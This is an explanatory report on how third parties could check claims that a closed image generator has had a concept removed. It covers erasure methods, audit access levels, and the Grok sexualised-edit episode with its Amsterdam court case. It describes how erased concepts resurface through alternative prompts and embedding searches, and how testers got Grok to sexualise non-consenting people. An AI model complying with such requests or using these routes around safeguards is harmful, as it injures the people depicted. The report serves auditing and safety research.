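# How third parties could verify that a closed image generator has had a concept removed

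## What a claim of removal asserts, and the levels of access that could test it

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that turns a written description into a picture. Some developers, such as Stability AI with Stable Diffusion, release the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it draws. Anyone with a suitable computer can download these weights and examine or alter them. OpenAI's image generators are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights private and outsiders can use the model only through a product such as ChatGPT or a paid interface.

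Developers of open and closed image generators face demands that their models stop producing certain things, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a film studio's character. Researchers call the thing to be removed a concept, a term that also covers ordinary objects, which make convenient test cases. A sceptic can run an open model at home to check whether the concept has gone, but for a closed model has only the company's statement and the product's outputs. Whether an outsider could do better depends on what exactly the company is claiming, which is often less clear than it sounds, and on how much of the system the outsider can access.

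### From prompt to picture

What users think of as "the model" is usually a chain of components. The middle of the chain is well documented for Stable Diffusion, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the words. A denoising model starts from a latent, a compressed array of random noise, and predicts at each step how much of the array is noise so that the system can remove some of it. After the last step, a decoder expands the denoised latent into an image.

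The embedding enters at every denoising step, mainly through layers called cross-attention, and the system can turn its influence up or down. At each step the denoising model makes one prediction with the embedding and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ is the embedding, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\alpha$ is a strength setting greater than 1. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts the picture. This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and the erasure method described below reverses that direction.

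A commercial product adds other components around this core. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026), the company's published account of the model's tests and safeguards, describes a language model that checks each request against OpenAI's policies before the image model receives it. A separate "safety reasoning model" then checks all text and pictures going into the generator, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. A product may also rewrite the prompt. The thinking mode in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) uses reasoning and live web search to turn a basic prompt into a final image, so the text that reaches the image model may differ from what the user typed.

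An outsider who asks such a product for a golf ball and gets none cannot tell which component is responsible. The image model inside a closed product also may not resemble Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card does not describe the image model's architecture.

### Four things a company may mean by removal

The simplest method is a filter, a separate component that blocks or rewrites prompts, or blocks finished images, without changing the model's weights. The checks in the Images 2.5 card are filters, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, presents them as checks on prompts and images. A company can keep a filter in place only while it controls the machine the filter runs on. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) notes that users could easily disable the first Stable Diffusion's filter for explicit images because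 the code was public. This is less of a problem for a closed product, whose users cannot access the filter's code.

A company may instead mean that it kept the concept out of the training data. In the September 2026 card, OpenAI says that it uses safety classifiers to "help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content" in training. Experience with open models suggests that this modest wording is appropriate. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on data from which they had filtered explicit images, using 150,000 hours of processor time. Gandikota and colleagues then gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 benchmark prompts, which tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of about half.

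The company may instead have trained a model to refuse. OpenAI (2025) claimed in March 2025 that the chat model in GPT-4o can decline to start image generation because of safety training it received after its main training run. Such a refusal gives no evidence about the picture that would have been generated. This claim is older than the others, and several image releases have followed it. The Images 2.5 card still describes refusals at the same point in the chain, but OpenAI now attributes them to "LLM-based policy checks" (an LLM is a large language model). That phrase could equally mean a trained behavior of the chat model or a separate filter, so the two categories are hard to distinguish in practice.

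The remaining possibility is concept erasure, which changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces the concept. OpenAI makes no claim of this kind in the Images 2.5 card. The strong claims for it come from researchers, who mostly work on open models and have developed many methods. Kim and Qi, who work at Amazon Bedrock, tabulate 26 representative methods and class 20 as changing weights, either through further training or by calculating new values directly. The other six intervene while the model is making the image. Researchers are still publishing new methods, including *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* and *TILDE*, which both appeared in July 2026.

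### How one erasure method works

Erased Stable Diffusion (Gandikota et al., 2023) is old for this field, but its short formula clearly shows what this type of edit does and does not constrain.

The method needs only the concept's name. It uses two copies of the model, a frozen original and a copy in training. At each training step the copy produces a partly denoised latent in response to the name, say "golf ball". The frozen original then makes two noise predictions for that latent, one with the name and one without any prompt. The difference between them is the concept's direction. The copy's target is the prediction without a prompt, minus a multiple of that direction:

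$$\text{target} = u - \eta\,(v - u)$$

Here $u$ is the frozen original's prediction without a prompt, $v$ is its prediction with the name, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The researchers ran 1,000 such steps.

The formula follows from a simple aim, which is to make an image $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

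The symbol $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. Bayes' rule lets one replace $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm then removes the constant $P(c)$ and leaves

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)]$$

A diffusion model's predicted noise is proportional to this kind of gradient, so replacing the gradients with noise predictions gives the training target.

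Suppose that, for one entry in the latent, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "golf ball". The concept's direction is the difference, 0.3, so with $\eta = 1$ the edited model's target for that prompt is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. With guidance at 7.5, a setting that Gandikota and colleagues used, the original model's prediction for "golf ball" becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The edited model's becomes 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, provided the edit left its prediction without a prompt at 0.2. Guidance therefore pushes the edited model's image away from golf balls.

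Removal often works well when the prompt names the concept. Gandikota and colleagues made ten edited models, each with one class of object erased, and generated 500 images per class. An image classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6 per cent of images on average, down from 78.2 per cent before editing. The rate for French horns fell from 99.6 to 0.4 per cent, but the rate for churches fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent because the edit removed the crosses but not the buildings. In a small user study of five modern artistic styles, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that an image was by the same artist as a set of real works. The average rating was 3.21 for the unedited model and 1.12 after editing.

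In the paper's abstract, the researchers went further and wrote that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The training objective does not support that claim. It sets a target only for the embedding of the concept's name, on latents that the copy produced in response to that name, so another embedding could still lead the denoising model to the same picture. The edit may also affect neighbouring prompts, because many computations share the same weights, but the objective does not guarantee this, and only testing can show whether it does.

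How far the effects of erasure spread depends on which weights the researchers train. The ESD-x variant alters only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. Gandikota and colleagues recommended it for artists because it removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves the styles of similar painters mostly unchanged. They recommended ESD-u, which alters the other layers, for nudity, because nudity can appear in response to prompts that never mention it. On the 4,703 benchmark prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of flagged images from 796 to 134.

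Two years later, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025), co-written by two of the method's inventors, reported that ESD-x models showed the erased concept in 3.6 per cent of images when the prompt named it and in 65.9 per cent when the researchers searched for an embedding that would evoke it. The paper distinguishes removal from avoidance, where the edit steers the model away from a concept it could still draw.

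*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari et al., 2023) describes a different kind of edit, which trains the model to treat a specific name as a generic one, so that a request for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, produces an ordinary cat. This edit has the same gap, because its training objective also concerns what happens when the prompt contains the name.

Stronger edits do more damage to the rest of the model's output. When the edit strength $\eta$ in Erased Stable Diffusion was raised from 1 to 10, the share of nudity cases removed rose from 83 to 92 per cent, but the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects rose from 7 to 34 per cent. A company that wants a good product therefore has a reason to choose the weaker edit, and it could say the concept had been "removed" in either case.

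### Three strengths of claim

Claims of removal can be sorted by what would make them false, whatever method the company used. A system-level claim is that the product, filters included, does not deliver the concept to users. A model-level claim is that the model without its filters does not produce the concept from text prompts. A weight-level claim is that nobody can recover the concept from the weights by changing the inputs, changing the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while generating an image) or training the model further.

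If the weight-level claim is true, so are the model-level and system-level claims, leaving aside pictures that users upload for editing. If the company made all three claims without qualification, a single image of the concept returned by the product in response to a text prompt refutes them all. Failing to get such an image from the product supports the system-level claim but, on its own, provides very little support for the other two.

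OpenAI's own figures for Images 2.5 are fairly encouraging evidence for a system-level claim. The company tested its full system with prompts written to provoke violations. For sexual content and the more detailed of its two models, Sunburst, 10.4 per cent of prompts ended in a safe image, 89.1 per cent in a block, and 0.52 per cent in a violating image that a user would have seen. The evidence is weaker than the two decimal places suggest. OpenAI does not publish the number of prompts, but the percentages for this category fit a set of 193, in which case 0.52 per cent is one image (a multiple of 193 would also fit). OpenAI cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts.

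The table shows almost nothing about how the model behaves without its filters. The 89.1 per cent covers every prompt that the safeguards stopped, and OpenAI does not separate requests refused before generation from finished pictures caught afterwards. For hateful content, 87.7 per cent of prompts ended in a safe image, so the filters stepped in much less often. For sexual content, safety seems to depend almost entirely on the filters. The 0.52 per cent figure is therefore a very poor estimate of how often the model itself makes sexual images, and OpenAI does not present it as one.

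Any such result also applies only to the version tested. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. The launch came eight weeks after the card for Images 2.5.

The weight-level claim poses its own difficulty because, with enough further training, a tester can get almost any concept out of almost any model, including one that never had it. Gandikota and colleagues note that other researchers have taught diffusion models entirely new subjects from a handful of images. To show that an edited model recovered a concept rather than learned it from scratch, the tester needs a comparison, ideally with a similar model that never saw the concept. If the edited model learns it much faster, some trace of the concept probably remained.

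### What a tester can reach

The standard vocabulary for access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which covers AI systems in general. The table below summarizes its scheme.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the tester's choice and the resulting outputs | Run test sets, write hostile prompts by hand, search for them automatically by trial and error |
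| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as input embeddings, some activations or output probabilities | All of the above, plus searches that use this information |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, run indirectly, with no means of copying the weights | All of the above, plus searches guided by gradients, study of the model's internals, further training |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | The same, plus copying the model |
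| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the company's internal test results | Check data and methods, design better-aimed tests; no queries unless combined with another level |

A gradient measures how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. Gradients can help a tester adjust an input step by step toward one that reveals the concept is still there, rather than relying on guesswork.

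Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is insufficient, for reasons that apply to concept removal. The space of possible inputs is too large to cover, so testers choose inputs that seem relevant and miss failures outside the usual test sets. A developer who has information about the tests can change how the system behaves on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. And a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the filters separately from the model. The first problem is serious for a model edited with ESD-x, because a tester could prompt it with Van Gogh's name ten thousand times, see almost no trace of his style, and still learn very little about how it responds to untested embeddings.

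If a company claims that it filtered its training data, no number of generated images can confirm the claim, because a model may fail to draw something for many other reasons. To verify it, a third party needs outside-the-box access, including access to the dataset, the filtering code and the records of the training run.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that any auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because the outputs an auditor gets by querying a system are evidence attributable to the system itself. Evidence from code, data or internals is less conclusive, in their view, because someone still has to infer from it what the system does. Black-box testing also exposes no trade secrets, costs less, and does not have to be redesigned each time the developer changes the system's internals. They accept that it is not always enough,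 since it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They would add other access where a particular audit calls for it, but doubt that auditors often need the entire training pipeline.

They decide how much access an audit needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, as a court does, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. For a removed concept, the choice of presumption greatly affects how much evidence is needed. A challenger needs only one genuine counterexample to overturn the presumption that the concept never appears. If the presumption is that it still appears in at least 1 per cent of images, the company has to overturn it, which at the usual 5 per cent error rate takes 299 clean images in a row, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Showing that the concept appears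 in fewer than one image in a thousand takes 2,995.

These calculations assume that the prompts are a random sample from an agreed pool, and the objection from Casper and colleagues applies most strongly to this assumption. The test bounds the failure rate for that pool, but not what a determined person could find by searching outside it. A model-level claim about text prompts in general, or a weight-level claim, also covers what such a search could find.

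The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and for removal claims, much of the dispute is resolved by specifying whether the claim is about the product or the weights. If it is about the product, Cen and Alur have the stronger argument, because querying the product tests the claim directly, while finding traces of a concept in the weights would not show that any user can obtain it. If the claim is about the weights, Casper and colleagues are right that no number of queries can confirm it.

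A company could let outsiders test the model-level claim by offering a raw endpoint, an interface that sends prompts straight to the model and returns its images with the filters switched off. This would still be black-box access by either paper's definition, since the tester sees only inputs and outputs. But it would remove the filters between the tester and the model, which Casper and colleagues describe as an obstacle, and the company would not have to share the model's weights.

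## Grok's restrictions of January 2026: testing through the public product

Most outsiders can check a claim of removal only by using the product as a customer would. Journalists, campaigners and researchers tested Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, this way after a wave of sexualised edits of real people's photographs at the end of 2025.

People can use Grok, which makes and edits images as well as text, through a stand-alone app, the website Grok.com, or a Grok tab inside the social network X, which belonged to xAI. They can also mention @grok in a public post on X, and the account replies in public. xAI restricted these four entry points differently, so test results depend heavily on which one each tester used.

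### The edits and the restrictions

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok.com that let users make adult images, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. Around 29 December, Musk announced that X users could ask Grok to edit pictures posted on the platform. The date is from the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), in a case described below. On 31 December he posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Users asked the @grok account to undress women and children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), put the account's output at 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's 31 December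 post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

The companies' lawyers later said that xAI responded around 4 January by strengthening its safeguards against sexualised images of children. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation through the @grok account to paying subscribers.

On 14 January X's safety team announced "technological measures to prevent the Grok account from allowing the editing" of pictures that show real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The wording literally describes photographs of people already in bikinis, but readers took it to mean edits that put people in them. This restriction applied worldwide, but only to the Grok account, and DW reported that it covered all users, including paying ones. X also promised to geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, meaning that it would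 refuse requests according to the user's location. According to The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted*, this second promise covered generation "via the Grok account and in Grok in X", and only where such images are illegal.

Both promises are narrow, system-level claims. X announced nothing about what the image model can draw. As Quartz pointed out, X conceded by geoblocking that the capability exists, since the model must still be able to make any picture that the system blocks only in some countries. A model-level claim would also have been awkward for a company that offered nudity on Grok.com, unless it used a different model there, which outsiders could not check.

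xAI probably could not have erased this concept, because a picture of a woman in a bikini looks the same whether or not she agreed to it. Concept erasure could remove bikinis or nudity for everyone, but it could not separate consensual images from nonconsensual ones. A system has to establish consent some other way or refuse the whole category.

### Counting what Grok posted

Because the @grok account replies in public, researchers could measure its output without prompting it. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics published the first large count in *Grok Unleashed* (2026). The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published larger estimates on 22 January.

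| Count | Images examined | Classification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, plus 100 images by hand | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | One AI model to find women, another to find sexual content, plus a selection by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
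| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | GPT-4.1-mini, plus all images of children by hand | 65% were sexualised; 101 showed children |

The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH counted images of any person in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, a definition that would include Musk's picture of himself. The Times counted only images of women and called its figure conservative.

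From its sample, CCDH estimated that there were 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error hardly affects the first number, because with 20,000 random images a share of 65 per cent is accurate to within one percentage point. The second is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone puts it anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classifier errors add further uncertainty. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, gives the classifier's F1 score as 95 per cent, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images it caught.

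None of these groups could see whether the person in a picture had agreed to it. Bouchaud has some indirect evidence. In a separate set of 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok, 95.3 per cent were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of those replies the user was not the author of the original post. (These posts included ordinary questions as well as requests for images.)

The counts have a more serious gap as evidence about the restrictions, because they measure the share of posted images that were sexualised, not the share of requests that Grok fulfilled. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* describes a Dublin doctoral student's sample of about 500 posts, nearly three quarters of which were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. That sample covers what users asked for, but it doesn't give a refusal rate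 either.

AI Forensics repeated its count and found that by 13–14 January the share of @grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. The group concluded that X had put some safeguards in place. This seems likely, but the fall is not a clean test of the measures X announced on the evening of the 14th. The paywall had been introduced a few days earlier, and verified users' share of image generations rose from 22 per cent to almost all. Some of the decline could therefore reflect a change in who was requesting images. AI Forensics also does not give the size of the later sample in its brief.

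### Asking Grok again

Testers had to prompt Grok to find out what it would still make. Conger and colleagues wrote that by 22 January the @grok account was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis, but it produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They added that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website. xAI's lawyers later said instead that further safeguards had covered Grok.com and both routes through X since at least 20 January.

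The Guardian reported on 16 January that its reporters had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and that they could post these clips on X with no sign of moderation. The Amsterdam court quotes this article. AI Forensics reported that Grok could still generate sexualised images of individuals on 20 January.

Reuters ran the most systematic repeat test and published it on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*). They framed their requests as abuse, often telling the chatbot that the subject had not consented. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes,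 Grok returned sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, and in 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In the second round, five days later, it returned them for 29 of 43 prompts.

The success rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent. This is weak evidence of improvement, because chance would produce a gap this large at least one time in ten even if nothing had changed between the rounds. The comparison with competitors is more informative. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts, so at least some current filters could recognise the requests that Grok fulfilled.

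Reuters' test does not show that X broke its promise about the @grok account, though. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, which carries more of the Reuters text, reports that the public account was no longer producing such images in the same numbers, while the chatbot still complied when users prompted it. X's promise to prevent edits worldwide covered only the account. The chatbot's images would have broken the geoblocking promise only if a reporter was using the Grok tab inside X and local law prohibited the image. Users had good reason to feel misled, but xAI could say that it had kept its promises as worded.

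### What the Amsterdam court accepted as proof

xAI's position became much easier to refute in March, when its lawyers made a broader claim. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, had demanded on 4 February that xAI and two X companies stop the generation of undressing images and of child sexual abuse material. It then sued in Amsterdam. In a letter of 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok's image generation permitted either. They named three entry points (the @grok account, the tab in X and Grok.com) and described safeguards that included "input filters" against certain classes of request. This is still a system-level claim, but it covers most of the product and leaves no room for exceptions.

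At a meeting on 9 March, Offlimits said that its own tests still produced such content. The lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Offlimits sent examples two days later and wrote that both free and paid Grok accounts could still produce illegal material.

The case was an application for urgent interim relief, so the judge had to decide what was plausible and did not hold a full trial of the facts. Offlimits submitted screenshots of a video that it had made with Grok on 9 March from a photograph of a real person, placing him in a sexualised context. It said that Grok had not checked for his consent, and the companies did not dispute this. The Amsterdam District Court accepted the video as sufficient to make it plausible that Grok still facilitated such images. The judge noted that Offlimits had made the video on a day when the companies were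 still denying that this was possible. (The judgment attributes the quoted denial to 9 March in one passage and to the letter of 6 March in another.)

Offlimits' second exhibit was a sexualised image of a fictional girl whom Offlimits described as about 14. The court could not establish her age with certainty and left the image's legal status open, but held that doubt remained about these safeguards too.

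The companies cited their terms of use and described their safeguards, but did not persuade the court that the measures worked. The judge found their account inconsistent because they said that generating child abuse material was impossible but also argued that no one could technically guarantee 100 per cent compliance. The judge also noted that the measures apparently did not cover the stand-alone app, and saw no reason for the omission.

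The companies had also rerun Offlimits' prompts, and the Grok tab in X had refused them. The court held that this was insufficient. A later refusal could have several explanations. Image generators involve chance, so a prompt that succeeds one time in twenty will fail ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. The retest may also have used a different interface, because the companies tested the tab in X and the judgment places Offlimits' video only "on Grok". Finally, a developer that has the exact prompts can block them without fixing anything else, as Casper and colleagues warned about audits in general. Nothing in the judgment suggests that xAI did this, but a retest by the company cannot rule it out.

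On 26 March the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing undressing images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing in the Netherlands material that Dutch law classes as child pornography. It barred the X companies from offering Grok on X while xAI was in breach, with a narrower order for the American company. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The judge remarked that they will owe nothing if they really make such images impossible. xAI must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how. This gives Offlimits another description of the safeguards, but no right to inspect them.

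### Pictures that were still online in June

In June 2026 Wired reported that sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok.com. Its journalists checked hundreds of public links and found dozens of highly sexualised creations, some photorealistic, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) dates the finding to the week of 12 June and adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly.

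The working links show that the pictures were still hosted. A link that opens in June may lead to a picture made in December or the day before, so without reliable creation dates, they don't establish that the generator still made such pictures. A company could also reduce the number of working links by deleting every old picture, without changing what the generator can make.

The January counts belong partly to each side of this distinction. They used pictures that were online, but the posts were dated, so the counts show that Grok produced those pictures within a known period.

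### What a success or a refusal establishes

Offlimits needed only one video to refute the lawyers' broad claim, but the January promises came with qualifications, each of which a tester has to match. The four entry points, two account types (free and paid) and two formats (still images and video) give up to sixteen combinations to test in one country on one day. Because of the geoblocking, a tester in a country where the images are legal could generate them repeatedly without contradicting X's second promise.

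The date is the hardest condition to control, because xAI can change a filter at any time without telling anyone. If a tester gets past the safeguards on 9 March, that shows they failed that day, but xAI can reply that it has since repaired them. The five details that xAI's lawyers requested, plus the country and the version if the product displays it, would make a sensible minimum record for any test of this kind. Prompts lose much of their value for later tests once they are handed over, so a tester could keep some back.

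Refusals are much less informative, because users could not tell which component caused them. Sending @grok the same prompt another thousand times would give a better estimate of how often it fails, but would not show whether a filter or the image model was responsible.

Testers can learn somewhat more by comparing entry points. If the app returns a picture that the @grok account refuses, and the same model serves both, then the model can draw it and something else is blocking it on the account. This is very probably what happened with Grok, since the refusals varied with the entry point, X announced that some would vary with the country, and the lawyers wrote of input filters. But most of this evidence comes from the companies' own statements, and the inference depends on the entry points sharing a model, which no one can verify through the public product. If every entry point had refused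 everywhere, an outsider could not have distinguished a thorough filter from an erased concept.

### Who may run the tests

Anyone can use Grok, but xAI's terms prohibit the content that a tester would be trying to produce and make users responsible for what they generate. Musk announced on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Reuters avoided part of the problem by using photographs of its own staff, which works for adults who agree to take part.

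Groups that only collect public posts also face resistance. X sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from the platform for an earlier study. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. In January, the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok's introduction on X. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the Commission had fined X €120 million a month earlier, partly for giving researchers inadequate access to data.

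The law prevents almost all direct testing for sexual images of children. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* notes that US federal law bars producing them, and a tester who got Grok to generate one would have produced it. xAI told the Amsterdam court that it had not tested prompts with underage ages for the same reason. The judge found this hard to reconcile with xAI's certainty that such prompts could not work. Without specific legal protection, outsiders can only examine images that other people have already made. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire this way. The method worked because @grok posted its images publicly, but it misses any that users of the app or Grok.com keep private.

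## Unfiltered model endpoints and the United Kingdom's authorised testers

A raw endpoint, which bypasses the filters, would let testers determine whether a filter or the image model is responsible when a picture fails to appear, which the Grok testers could not do. If the raw endpoint returns golf balls and the public product does not, the filters are blocking them, so the model-level claim is false, though the system-level claim may be true. If the raw endpoint returns no golf balls either, the tester has evidence for the model-level claim, at least for the prompts tried.

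The tester would still not know why the model draws no golf balls. The company may have erased the concept or never trained the model on it, and the model-level claim is the same in both cases. The tester also could not verify the weight-level claim, because a raw endpoint gives no access to the weights.

### What the company has to switch off and hold still

"Unfiltered access" is loose enough that a company could honestly use it for access that makes the test worthless. The company has to turn off its filters on both prompts and finished images. It also has to turn off prompt rewriting, because a language model that quietly rewords the request can hide a failure of the image model.

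Some systems may have no separate filter to disable because the company has trained its chat model to decline requests, as OpenAI claimed for GPT-4o. The company would then have to bypass the chat model, or the tester would have to record refusals separately so that a refusal is not counted as a clean image.

The company also has to name a version of the model and keep it unchanged until the test ends. The tester needs to set the random seed, the number from which the system generates its starting noise. A diffusion model should return almost exactly the same picture each time it runs with the same version, prompt, settings and seed. If the version and seed had been fixed in the Amsterdam case, the companies' rerun of Offlimits' prompts would have been a real check on the original result.

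Control of guidance matters because an edit that looks thorough at the product's usual setting may be weaker at another. In the earlier worked example, the edited model's prediction for "golf ball" was 0.3 below its prediction without a prompt. A guidance strength of 7.5 widens that gap to 2.25, but a strength of 1 leaves it at 0.3. Pictures made with low guidance also follow the prompt less closely, so the concept will not necessarily come back, but a tester who cannot change the setting cannot check.

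Finally, the testers need permission to generate thousands of images and a promise that the company will not log their prompts, because it could block those prompts before the next test. The company has good reason to monitor access to an unfiltered generator, so one compromise would be to log the number and time of queries but not their text. The testers could also give the company a cryptographic hash of their prompt list in advance. This short fingerprint would commit them to the list without revealing it, so the company could later confirm that they had not chosen their prompts after seeing the results.

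None of this proves that the endpoint runs the same model as the product, a problem that secure enclaves are meant to address.

### Eleven erasure methods tested through prompts alone

In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) designed EraseEval, a protocol for this level of access. The tester supplies text and receives an image, and doesn't need to know the model's architecture or weights. Fuchi and Takagi tried it on 11 erasure methods and 18 concepts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now an old model. The concepts were six objects, four artistic styles, four pieces of copyrighted content such as Pikachu, and four celebrities.

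Their first criterion concerns prompts that name the concept. The concept should disappear, but the rest of the request should survive, so a model that has lost Elon Musk should respond to his name with a picture of some other person. The protocol has GPT-4o write captions for an image from the original model and one from the edited model, then measures how similar the captions are:

$$M_1 = \lambda \cos(\text{TE}(\text{cap}), \text{TE}(\text{cap}_C))$$

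TE is a text encoder, which turns each caption into a vector (a list of numbers). The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The factor $\lambda$ is 0, which makes the score zero, if both the captioner and a separate detector find the concept in the edited model's image. Otherwise $\lambda$ is 1.

The next criterion is whether the concept returns when a prompt alludes to it without naming it. GPT-4o writes candidate prompts, and the researchers keep those that produce the concept in the original model. But they wrote the prompts for four concepts by hand and took those for three celebrities from an existing benchmark. The score $M_2$ has the same form as $M_1$ but compares the two images directly instead of their captions.

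The last criterion is whether the model still generates images unrelated to the removed concept well, which the researchers check with 1,000 ordinary captions. $M_3$ falls as the images match their captions less well than the original model's did. $M_4$ falls as the images become less realistic by a standard statistical measure, and reaches zero when that measure is at least twice as bad as the original model's.

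The overall score is the fourth root of the product of all four, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero.

| Concepts | Named in the prompt ($M_1$), lowest to highest method | Alluded to ($M_2$), lowest to highest method | Best overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.485 to 0.957 | 0.279 to 0.659 | 0.877 |
| Artistic styles | 0.928 to 0.977 | 0.178 to 0.578 | 0.790 |
| Copyrighted content | 0.940 to 0.970 | 0.425 to 0.688 | 0.898 |
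| Celebrities | 0.938 to 0.969 | 0.477 to 0.749 | 0.904 |

The results for artistic styles are the most worrying for anyone relying on simple tests. All 11 methods did well when the prompt named the artist, and almost all did badly when it did not. Erased Stable Diffusion, the method described at the start, scored 0.953 for named styles and 0.178 for allusions, the lowest of the 11. This is roughly to be expected from a training objective that covers only the concept's name. After erasure with another method, SPM, a model still generated images in Van Gogh's style when the prompt asked for one of his best-known subjects without naming him.

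The results for objects depended heavily on which object the researchers chose. Every method removed tenches (a kind of fish), gas pumps and golf balls fairly reliably, but many methods failed on some or all of cats, dogs and frogs. Erased Stable Diffusion's average of 0.485 is close to the average of three successes at about 0.96 and three complete failures. The easier objects come from Imagenette, a small public image set that also supplied the French horns and churches in Gandikota and colleagues' original experiment. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that good results on that set are weak evidence that a method can erase concepts. By the same reasoning, a company should not be able to choose which removed concept an outsider tests.

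EraseEval's overall score is a poor guide to whether a removal claim is true, because it also rewards methods for leaving the rest of the model intact. One method, SDD, scored zero overall in every category because it ruined unrelated pictures, yet it had the highest score of any method for allusions to artistic styles. A company that used SDD could therefore be telling the truth about removal even though its product was terrible. SDD also scored at least 0.937 on $M_1$ throughout, which suggests that the caption comparison is barely affected by even severe damage and that $M_1$ mostly reflects whether the detectors found the concept. A third party checking a company's claim should report that detection result separately, as a plain rate.

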